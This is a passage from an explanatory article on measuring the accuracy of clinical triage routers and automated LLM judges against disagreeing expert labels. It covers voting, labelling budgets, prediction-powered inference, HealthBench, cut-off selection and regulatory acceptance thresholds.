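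The method also assumes that the doctors' errors are independent among questions with the same true class. If B and C share a wrong rule, their agreement raises the method's estimates of their accuracy and lowers its estimate of A's. Dorner and Hardt describe a similar weakness in research on training classifiers, where statistical methods that use every separate label beat majority voting if their assumptions hold but can fail if they don't. For three doctors and 200 questions, majority vote is the safer default. A developer can still run Dawid–Skene and reread the questions on which the two methods differ.

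### A different panel and a different score

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who each rated the same 60 sets of readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.383. Consultant C2 rated two cases C and six E, while consultant C8 rated 22 cases C and one E.

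The team trained a model on each consultant's ratings, then ran the models on 2,600 sets of readings from another hospital database. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The correct answer was A for patients who survived and E for those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254. When the team took the vote only among consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, the F1 rose to 0.438.

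Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the two scores. If the F1 was averaged over all cases in the usual way, it equals accuracy, and always answering A would have scored 0.50. The test also counted every answer from B to D as wrong, which favours consultants who use the ends of the scale. Two of the three consultants whose ratings were easiest to learn had the models most likely to predict that a patient would leave alive. When the team used readings from five hours and counted more of the middle of the scale as A or E, the selected panel was only slightly better than the full one. Passonneau's study of art history annotators also found that learnable labels are not necessarily good ones.

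The same study found little sign of a "super expert" whose labels should settle disputes. The ratings were anonymous, so the team didn't know who was senior. Instead, it checked whether the consultants whose ratings were easiest to reproduce also had the models that performed best on the outside data. The correlation was 0.51, but with 11 consultants its 95% interval is roughly −0.13 to 0.85, which is too wide to settle the question.

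In a study of Healthily, an online symptom checker, a new panel of GPs changed the reference labels. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022) used 139 vignettes from the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, which had given each one a triage level. Three independent GPs then chose their own levels from the text alone. The college had labelled 32 vignettes as needing urgent care, while the GPs labelled 45, 38 and 83. If a developer had used only the third GP's labels, 60% of the test cases would have been urgent.

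The team merged the college's answers with those of the GPs. Healthily's triage accuracy was 43.3% against the college's labels and 61.9% against the merged ones. Adding the GPs' answers doesn't explain all of this rise, because the college had based triage on the most likely diagnosis, while the merged labels used the most severe one. The way the researchers counted missing answers also seems to have changed. Healthily's output doesn't depend on the reference labels, yet the results list 127 sessions without a triage recommendation in the first comparison and 14 in the second. Without those sessions, accuracy rises from 56% to 63%. The number of missing diagnoses hardly changed between the comparisons. Healthily's suggestions included the first-choice diagnosis in 37.4% of sessions with the college's labels and 41.2% with the merged ones.

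El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for comparing symptom checkers, and recommend testing the checkers with real patients against a panel of physicians. Real patients would make the questions more realistic, but the physicians could still disagree. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* notes that a vignette may have more than one correct triage level, because the first description of a complaint often lacks the test results needed to decide between them.

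### Audits of finished test sets

Researchers can also look for wrong labels after a test set is in use. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious images in six dermatology test sets, and several dermatologists then checked those images. The team removed irrelevant images and near duplicates and estimated how many labels were wrong. Starting with the suspicious images saves experts a great deal of time.

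The suspicious cases in a router's test set should also include some questions where the router matched the label, because both may be wrong in the same way.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can keep a probability for each class instead of forcing one answer. If three of five doctors call a message urgent and two call it routine, a router that chooses "urgent" scores 0.6 on it and one that chooses "routine" scores 0.4. On a test with 150 unanimous questions and 50 on which the doctors split three to two, the highest possible score is (150 + 50 × 0.6) / 200, or 90%.

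A single reference label can leave out a dangerous diagnosis that most of the experts listed. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Their data set has photographs of 419 skin conditions, and several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. The usual way to combine the rankings gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third, and so on. In one case with six dermatologists, haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, gets 3.5 points and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets 3.3 (if tied conditions all receive full points). The single label would be haemangioma, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma.

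Stutz and colleagues compared two classifiers that each suggested three conditions for this case. Both included haemangioma, so both would count as correct against the single label, but only one included melanoma. The team then used a statistical model of the rankings to draw many plausible sets of probabilities, and checked how often each classifier's suggestions included the most likely condition. The classifier that suggested melanoma included it in every draw, and the other did in 70% of draws. At least a quarter of all cases had significant uncertainty about the top diagnosis. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on the probabilities drawn, and was typically overestimated when scored against single labels.

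Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a similar problem with lists of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a stated rate. They used voted labels to set the length of the lists and aimed for a rate of 72%, but the lists fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own labels.

One argument for forcing a single answer is that a router must choose one action for each message. The pregnant woman in the Iowa collection either comes to hospital at three in the morning or waits. Probabilities estimated from a few doctors are also rough. If three of five doctors call a message urgent, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all such doctors who would agree is 23% to 88%. A split may also only reflect unclear instructions, which the developer can fix. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) suggests finding the source of the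 disagreement before deciding whether to force one answer. Assuming one true label is defensible if the disagreement comes mainly from ambiguous questions, but if annotators differ in stable ways, it is better to preserve their differences.

The choice also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes recovering a hidden true label, as Dawid and Skene tried to do, from matching the spread of opinion among people. The developer of an emergency router needs the true label, because a router that matched the opinions of a typical group of doctors would miss heart attacks as often as they do.

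A practical compromise is to give every case a single label for the main score and also report accuracy by level of expert agreement. Elangovan and colleagues did this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference labels for nine findings, and three others took the test. The three matched the panel's majority label 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but 63% of the time when the panel had split three to two. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, both since replaced by newer models. On the split cases, their F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models'. A single score over all the cases would have hidden most of the radiologists' advantage, and dropping the split cases would show it clearly but make the test easier than real work.

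All of this requires the developer to keep each expert's labels separately. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a public collection in which three dermatologists had all judged 318 cases clear enough to diagnose. Partly because of how the release stored their diagnoses, the evaluation could use only 78 of these cases, which were harder than the rest. Kilicoglu and colleagues lacked the staff to adjudicate all 2,614 of their consumer questions, so they published both annotators' labels and used agreement between pairs of annotators to estimate how far to trust each one.

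### How to spend 600 labels

A developer who can afford 600 expert labels could have 600 questions labelled once or 200 labelled three times. The table assumes a router with a true accuracy of 90%, two classes, doctors who are each right 88.7% of the time, and independent errors. The last column uses the formula from the previous section to correct the score for wrong labels, assuming the developer knows exactly how many labels are wrong.

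| Plan | Labels that are right | Expected score | 95% margin on the score | 95% margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, one label each | 88.7% | 81.0% | ±3.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 200 questions, three labels each | 96.5% | 87.2% | ±4.6 points | ±5.0 points |

Labelling 600 questions once gives a narrower interval but a more biased score than labelling 200 questions three times. The correction removes the bias, but it requires an estimate of how often the doctors are wrong, which single labels can't provide. If the developer uses 100 of the 600 labels for second opinions to get that estimate, the margin after correction grows to about seven points. With three labels on each question, the developer can estimate this rate from the same labels, and the margin stays close to five points. Labelling 200 questions three times is therefore the better plan here for measuring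 one router's accuracy.

The answer is different for choosing between two routers, because wrong labels lower both scores. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with two classes and a large enough budget, one label on each of many questions gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. With three labels per question, majority voting multiplies the expected gap between the two scores by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.2 for these doctors and cannot exceed 1.5. Spreading the same labels over three times as many questions helps more, because it divides the standard error by √3, or 1.73. If the routers are 90% and 85% accurate and make independent errors, the chance of picking the better one is about 98% with 600 single labels and 92% with 200 majority votes.

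Dorner and Hardt note that the result can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if voting improves the labels mainly on questions where the better one has the advantage. It can also fail if unlabelled questions are expensive, as they may be when a clinic has to obtain consent and remove personal details. One doctor should not supply all 600 labels, because that doctor's habits would then affect every question. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking raters' consistent habits into account raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a toxicity data set and from 40 to 100 on another. Few developers could hire that many doctors, but they can divide the questions among several and collect one label for each.

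A rare class needs yet another plan. If 4% of questions are non-clinical, 600 questions contain about 24 of them and 200 contain eight. But with single labels, the doctors would mislabel about 65 clinical questions as non-clinical, so only a quarter of the questions labelled non-clinical would actually be non-clinical. Real doctors probably make fewer mistakes on obviously clinical questions. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest.

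Here, the developer could have every question labelled once, then get two more opinions on each one the first doctor calls non-clinical, without revealing the first label. The budget would then cover about 466 questions. After a majority vote, about 27 would be labelled non-clinical, 16 of them correctly, compared with 8 of 15 if the developer had 200 questions labelled three times. The plan would still miss about two non-clinical questions that the first doctor called clinical, so the developer should also get a second opinion on a random sample of the questions the first doctor called clinical.

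## Using automated judges alongside a few expert labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid freelance physicians $25 an hour to rate answers to patients' questions, and an overall rating took about four minutes per answer. At those rates, three ratings for each of 1,000 answers would take 200 hours and cost about $5,000. A developer who then changed the system would have to pay again to have its new answers rated.

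Many evaluators therefore leave most of the grading or labelling to an automated judge, a language model used in place of an expert. They check the judge against a small sample labelled by experts. Most published checks concern judges that grade answers, not judges that sort questions. But a grade is usually a choice between two or three categories, such as whether an answer meets a criterion, so the same arithmetic applies to a judge that supplies reference labels for a router.

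### Comparing the judge with the experts

The usual check compares how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other. If the judge agrees with an expert at least as often, evaluators tend to treat it as equivalent to another expert. As with routers, if there are two classes and errors are independent, the judge passes when it is at least as accurate as the experts, so less accurate experts make the check easier to pass. The next table shows this for a judge that is right 85% of the time.

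| Accuracy of each expert | Two experts agree | Judge and expert agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% | Fails by 9 points |
| 85% | 74.5% | 74.5% | Just passes |
| 75% | 62.5% | 67.5% | Passes by 5 points |

The judge is the same in every row, so an evaluator could make it pass the check by hiring less careful experts or giving them vaguer instructions.

The check is also unfair if the judge and the experts are scored against different reference labels. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations for use in Japan. Two physicians independently decided whether an AI system's answers met set criteria, and agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. Against the settled labels, all nine automated judges scored higher than the physicians had against each other. The best judge had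 an F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians.

Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that the settled labels help to explain the gap, but the labels may explain all of it. Each criterion is either met or not met, so when the two physicians disagreed, the settled label had to match one of them. On average, each physician matched the settled labels on 75.6% of decisions plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%, which is slightly above the best judge. That figure is biased in the physicians' favour, because the settled labels came partly from them. A fair figure would fall somewhere between 75.6% and 87.8%, so the study does not show that any of the judges was better than a single physician.

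*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a fairer design. Three physicians graded 1,296 criteria, and the automated judge had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against their majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, whose disagreements a fourth physician settled. The judge's lead came partly from the stages of reasoning where the physicians disagreed most, and the paper warns against treating its higher scores in those stages as an advantage.

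### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known medical test that relies on an automated judge. It contains 5,000 scenarios and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, assigning positive points for good content and negative points for errors. The original judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

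Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 was higher than the 0.672 that *MeditronFO* (2026) reports for physicians when each is scored against the others. GPT-4.1 therefore passed the usual check, but that check covered only 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on. It provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

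Two judges can both exceed the physicians' macro-F1 and still give very different scores. *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B, whose macro-F1 of 0.698 is also above the physicians' figure. With the new judge, the score of one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, rose by 6.9 points on the full test and by 11.6 points on its hard subset. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. *MedPsy* (2026) used three other judges, which gave different scores but ranked its released models in the same order. A judge's ranking is therefore easier to trust than its scores. If a system has to reach a fixed score, a lenient judge could pass it when a stricter one would not.

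In April 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. Its score is adjusted for answer length because length can influence automated grading (*InclusionMed*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4, since replaced, scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, but it also released the data for others to use.

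### What physicians agree on in CQA-Eval

How well physicians agree depends on what they are judging. Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online clinical service. Each question had one answer from physicians and one from each of two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians took part, and three of them rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated it once as a whole (the coarse design) and once sentence by sentence (the fine-grained design), using up to six sentences per answer.

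| Quality | Coarse | Fine-grained, by two scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Rating single sentences works well for correctness because each one contains something specific to check. Relevance depends on the whole answer, since a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be needed to understand the next one. A physician judging how well an answer communicates risks has to notice what is missing, and neither design made that easy.

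The figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories. Like Gwet's AC1, it can be high simply because nearly all ratings fall in one category. Average correctness ratings in the fine-grained design ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. If the physicians had each called a random 97% of sentences correct and put the rest in one other category, their kappa would still have been about 0.91. The 0.90 in the table therefore doesn't show that they would pick out the same wrong sentences.

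Bologna and colleagues also used GPT-4o, since superseded, as a judge. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, and sometimes better. The researchers recommend using such judges to supplement experts when experts are scarce, but not to replace them.

An automated judge can also agree with experts because it shares their biases. The physicians' answers, which were the shortest on average, scored 0.78 for correctness in the coarse design, where experts rated whole answers, but 0.99 in the fine-grained one. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the coarse raters mistook length for quality. If so, a judge that also marked down short answers would agree with those raters more often, and would seem better in the usual comparison with expert labels.

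### Correcting the judge with expert labels

Instead of asking whether a judge is good enough, an evaluator can measure its error and remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades all N questions, and experts grade a random n of them. The estimate is the judge's average over all the questions plus the experts' average correction on the labelled ones:

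estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the judge's grade on question i and yᵢ is the expert's. The first sum covers all N questions and the second covers only the n that experts labelled.

Suppose a judge grades a router on 2,000 questions and marks 88% of its choices as right. Experts grade a random 200 of them. On those 200, the judge marks 172 choices as right and the experts mark 162, so the average correction is −10/200, or −5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 88% minus 5 points, or 83%. The experts' labels alone would give 81%. The corrected estimate is higher because the judge marks only 86% of the sample as right, which suggests those questions are a little harder than the rest.

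The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the sample is a small part of the whole set,

SE² ≈ (variance of f)/N + (variance of y − f)/n

In the example, suppose the judge passed 14 of the 200 answers that the experts failed, and failed four that they passed. The 95% margin is then about ±4.3 points, compared with ±5.4 for the expert labels alone. Getting the same margin without a judge would take about 300 expert labels, so the judge's 2,000 grades add as much precision as about 100 more expert labels. If the judge and the experts disagreed on more than about one question in seven, the margin would be wider with the judge than without it. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving a poor judge less weight.

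The method works even if the judge is biased or shares mistakes with the router, since the experts' labels correct for those errors. But the experts have to label a random sample, or one in which each question had a known chance of selection, so that the evaluator can weight the results. The method estimates what the experts would have said about all 2,000 questions, so any mistakes the experts share stay in the result.

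### The Redpine Science evaluation

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, October 2026) shows how much can depend on a few expert labels. Dorm and Vesterbacka, who both work for the Swedish company Redpine, tested its service, which lets AI systems search peer-reviewed papers.

The test had 179 questions on cardiology, neuroimmunology, sepsis and immunology. Claude Opus 5 wrote each question from one paper in Redpine's collection, along with two to four claims that a good answer must state. Three biomedical experts with PhDs reviewed the questions. Claude Opus 5 then answered every question twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and Redpine Science. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided which of the required claims each answer stated.

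The automated judge counted 70.2% of the claims as stated in the answers with web search alone and 80.1% with Redpine Science added. The average gain was 10.0 points (interval +5.8 to +14.2). The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the judge's errors.

To check the judge, all three experts labelled both answers to a core of 22 questions, and each expert labelled six more questions alone. On the core, the gain was 24.9 points by the experts' labels and 29.9 by the judge's, so the average correction was −5.0. The simple formula would give 10.0 − 5.0, or +5.0 points. The published estimate is +15.5, with an interval from −1.9 to +33.0.

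The difference comes from weighting. The gain measured by the judge was three times as large on the core as on the full set, a difference of more than three standard errors. A simple random sample of the 179 questions would rarely differ this much from the full set, so Dorm and Vesterbacka were right to use weights. But the experts labelled only two questions from a group of 88 where the judge had found no gain. If those two count equally, each represents 44 questions, or a quarter of the test. If the experts credited Redpine Science with one extra claim out of three on just one of them, the overall estimate would rise by about eight points. A simple random sample of 22 questions would have included about 11 from this group.

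Dorm and Vesterbacka conclude that the expert labels support the direction of the gain, but that its size depends on the automated judge's estimate. For the full set, even the direction is uncertain because the corrected interval includes zero. The experts found a clear gain on the core questions, but the gain measured by the judge was also unusually large on those questions.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim, and 0.49 when the experts also had to separate contradicted claims from those the answer didn't address. Both values were below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 that Dorm and Vesterbacka had set before the labelling began, so they did not conclude whether the automated judge was adequate. The judge would have easily passed the usual check, since its average kappa against each expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48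 between experts. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that this check gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more.

Claude models wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. A general preference for Claude's style would not explain the gain, because the same model wrote both sets of answers. With a second, non-generative judge from another company, the gain was 9.5 points. A more serious concern is that every question came from a paper that Redpine Science could find. The gain was 14.6 points when the paper was behind a paywall and 6.7 points when it was free to read. Expert grading can't correct for this, because the advantage comes from the choice of questions.

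### Thousands of grades from 108 sessions

A large number of grades can make a judge's error rate look more certain than it is. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysAssistBench, which tests AI systems on helping a doctor by searching records and questioning a simulated patient. Each session has four turns, and GPT-5.4-mini grades each turn against several criteria. To check this judge, trained annotators graded the same 3,864 items from 108 English and 108 Chinese sessions. They agreed with the judge on 3,685 items (95.37%), and Du and colleagues give a margin of ±0.66 percentage points.

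The margin is calculated as if the 3,864 items were independent. But each turn in a session builds on the last, so a judge that misreads a patient's record early on may also get several later grades wrong. The English and Chinese sessions also appear to be two versions of the same 108 cases, which would mean about 36 items per case. If items from the same case had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 4.5 and the margin would be ±1.4 points. With perfect correlation, the margin would be about ±4 points. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) found in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a study of medical image questions, that treating five models' answers to each question as independent made 26.9% of answers appear safe to accept without review, when the valid figure was 6.0%.

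Even with a wider margin, the judge agreed well with the annotators. The tested answers met about 70% of the criteria, so chance agreement would be about 58% and kappa about 0.89. But the annotators were AI and language researchers, not physicians, so we can't tell from their labels whether a doctor would accept the judge's clinical decisions.

All the checked answers also came from one model, GLM-5, although the judge ranked 14 models. GLM-5 finished first in English, 1.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. That order could be wrong if the judge scored GLM-5 even slightly more leniently than Claude, and labels for GLM-5 alone can't rule this out. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also ranked itself. It placed itself twelfth in English, which doesn't suggest much bias towards its own answers, but its true score could be lower still.

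### When the judge and the system share errors

A judge built on the same model as a router may misread the same questions. Take two routers that are each 90% accurate on two classes, and a judge that is also 90% accurate. The first router's errors are independent of the judge's. The second uses the same model as the judge, and both are wrong on 8% of questions. The formula for shared mistakes between routers and experts gives these results:

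| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 82% | 96% |
| Correction needed | +8 points | −6 points |

The judge would give the second router a false 14-point lead. Comparing the judge's labels with those of perfect experts would not reveal the problem, because the judge would agree with them on 90% of questions in either case. Prediction-powered inference would reveal it, but only with a separate correction for each router. The experts need to label each question only once, since they can use the same labels to find where both routers and the judge went wrong. But when a judge grades written answers, the experts have to grade a sample of answers from every system.

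Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They checked whether each judge favoured a model from its own family more than a control judge did, and none met their criterion for bias. But they warn that judges can agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a bias. No dental hygiene expert had graded the answers, so the study can't show whether any of the judges was accurate. Its checks are meant to discard unsuitable judges before experts spend time on the rest.

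Experts and judges can also miss the same error because they follow the same instructions. In one of the Japanese consultations, about acute chest pain, the translated criteria still required the answer to give a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers met that criterion, and a physician who applied it as written would have agreed with the judge every time. After physicians adapted the criterion to Japan, where the number is 119, 48 answers met it.

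Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this weakness by adding one medical error, such as a wrong dose, to otherwise unchanged answers. Clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. On both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, the score most often stayed the same. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% expected by chance, and close to 50% of the time on HealthBench Professional.

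Using a different judge made little difference on HealthBench because most of the criteria didn't mention the altered fact. An expert who grades only those criteria would miss the error too. Evaluators should therefore also ask experts for an overall verdict on each sampled answer before showing them the criteria.

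## Setting the accuracy a routing system must reach

A clinic that knows a router's accuracy still has to decide whether the router is good enough to use. The acceptance threshold is the performance the developer must demonstrate before the router is used, such as a recall of 95% on emergencies. It is easily confused with the cut-off, a setting inside the router. Many routers give each message a score, and the cut-off is the score at which they switch from one category to another.

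Lowering the cut-off of an emergency router makes it flag more messages, so its recall rises and its specificity falls. An acceptance threshold for recall alone is worthless, because a router that flags every message has a recall of 100%. The developer also has to fix the cut-off before the acceptance test, because the result won't apply to the router the clinic is using if someone changes the cut-off afterwards.

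### Choosing the cut-off

A common way to choose a cut-off is to maximise the Youden index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950. With recall R and specificity S, it is

J = R + S − 1

The Youden index is 0 for a router that flags messages at random and 1 for a perfect one. A one-point drop in recall lowers it as much as a one-point drop in specificity. When the two classes are the same size, as in the validation sets that Sato and colleagues used to set LENOHA's cut-offs, the cut-off with the highest index also has the highest accuracy.

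For an emergency router, the two errors do very different amounts of harm. Let p be the probability that a message is an emergency, M the harm from missing an emergency, and F the harm from a false alarm. Leaving the message in the routine queue has an expected harm of pM, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. Flagging is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

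If missing an emergency is as bad as 100 false alarms, the router should flag any message with more than a 1/101 (about 1%) chance of being an emergency. That includes a message that is 98% likely to be routine.

The next table applies this to an invented router that scores messages from 0 to 100. It handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 are emergencies. The last three columns give the total harm, in units of one false alarm's harm, for three opinions about how bad a miss is.

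| Cut-off score | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Youden index | Harm if a miss equals 10 false alarms | Harm if it equals 100 | Harm if it equals 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 99 | 0.69 | **399** | 3,099 | 15,099 |
| 60 | 15 | 396 | 0.81 | 546 | 1,896 | 7,896 |
| 40 | 8 | 990 | **0.82** | 1,070 | **1,790** | 4,990 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,980 | 0.77 | 2,010 | 2,280 | **3,480** |
| 10 | 1 | 3,960 | 0.59 | 3,970 | 4,060 | 4,460 |

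The best cut-off falls from 80 to 20 as a miss becomes more serious. Accuracy would be a poor guide to choosing the cut-off, because a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy at any cut-off in the table.

The Youden index picks the same cut-off as the column in which a miss equals 100 false alarms, and this is no accident. The expected harm per message, with prevalence π, is

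π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)(1 − S)F

Maximising the Youden index minimises (1 − R) + (1 − S), which gives the same answer as minimising harm only if πM equals (1 − π)F. At a prevalence of 1%, that happens when M is 99 times F. Because the index weights the two error rates equally, maximising it allows more false alarms per emergency caught as emergencies become rarer. A developer who uses it therefore implicitly assumes a ratio of M to F, and that ratio changes with the prevalence of emergencies among the messages.

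Few doctors could say offhand how many false alarms a missed emergency is worth, so it is easier for a clinic to compare two cut-offs in the table. Moving the cut-off from 40 to 20 catches five more emergencies and adds 990 false alarms, or 198 for each extra emergency caught. The clinic can decide whether that is a good use of its nurses' time. It may not have enough nurses to handle the extra alarms, in which case the lower cut-off could do harm by delaying answers to real emergencies. The formula does not account for this because it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are.

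The 1% cut-off also requires real probabilities, which a router's scores may not be. A router trained on equal numbers of emergencies and routine messages might give a message a 50% chance of being an emergency. If only 1% of the clinic's messages are emergencies, the odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which lowers the chance to 1%. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 10 of 1,000 messages with similar scores turn out to be emergencies, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share is 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true share could be above or below the cut-off.

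### Turning a threshold into a test

Suppose a clinic requires an accuracy of 95%, and a router sorts 96 of 100 test questions correctly. The observed score is above the threshold, but a router with a true accuracy of 91% would score at least this high about one time in 20. The clinic should instead require the lower confidence bound to be above the threshold. This bound can be one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end, because the clinic only needs to know whether the accuracy is too low.

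With no errors, the calculation is short. A router with a true accuracy of exactly 95% gets n questions right in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. For a test that allows c errors, n has to be large enough that

Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summing over k from 0 to c

This gives 93 questions with one error and 124 with two. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

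| Accuracy to demonstrate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers count only questions in the class that the threshold covers. To demonstrate 95% recall on emergencies, a developer needs 59 emergencies with none missed. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a random sample would need about 5,900 messages to include that many.

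The shortest test fails many good routers. A router with a true accuracy of 98% has only a 30% chance of answering 59 questions without an error. It has a 55% chance of passing the 124-question test and an 81% chance of passing the 234-question test, which allows six errors. A developer who expects to clear the threshold by a small margin should therefore plan a long test. Even a score of 960 out of 1,000 does not demonstrate 95% accuracy, because the lower bound on accuracy is 94.8%.

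The developer also has to choose the number of test questions in advance. If the developer instead started with 59 questions, extended the test to 93 if there was one error, and extended it again to 124 if there were two, a router with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would pass 9% of the time instead of 5%, because it would have three chances to pass.

### When wrong labels block a good router

All these numbers hold only if the reference labels are right. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the 98% accurate router from the earlier example scores 93.2% on average, or 932 matches on 1,000 questions. It needs 962 to demonstrate 95% accuracy, so it will almost certainly fail. Even a perfect router would pass only about one time in 20. A longer test would make the 98% accurate router even more likely to fail, because it would measure agreement with the labels, rather than accuracy, more precisely.

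If one doctor who is right 88.7% of the time labels the questions, a router that doesn't share the doctor's mistakes can't reach a threshold above 88.7%. If the labels instead come from a majority vote of three such doctors with independent errors, the router would need a true accuracy of 98.4% to score 95% on average.

The obvious remedy is to have specialists re-examine the questions where the router's answer differs from the label. They should also check a random sample of the matches, because reviewing the mismatches alone can only raise the router's score. A clinic that can't pay for this review should choose a threshold that its labels can support, because demanding 99% on labels that are 96% accurate favours routers that have learned the labellers' mistakes.

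### Where the number comes from

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, and Utah provides some recent examples. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a programme that lifts certain licensing rules for 12 months so that companies can try out AI services under supervision. One of these companies, Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree on more than 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

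A fixed threshold is easy to enforce, but how hard it is to meet depends on the mix of cases. If only four of the first 250 requests should be refused, a system that approved everything would agree with the physician on 246, or 98.4%, and pass. An earlier contract with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, guards against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for the requests the AI accepted and those it denied. If a system approved everything, the lack of denials in these reports would be easy to notice.

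The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that the company's chief executive co-wrote. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were aligned in 99.2%. At a 95% threshold, the system would fail on diagnosis but pass on treatment. Experts reviewed the mismatched diagnoses and judged the AI's superior in 36.1% of them, so a good part of the disagreement was not error by the AI.

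#### Parity with clinicians

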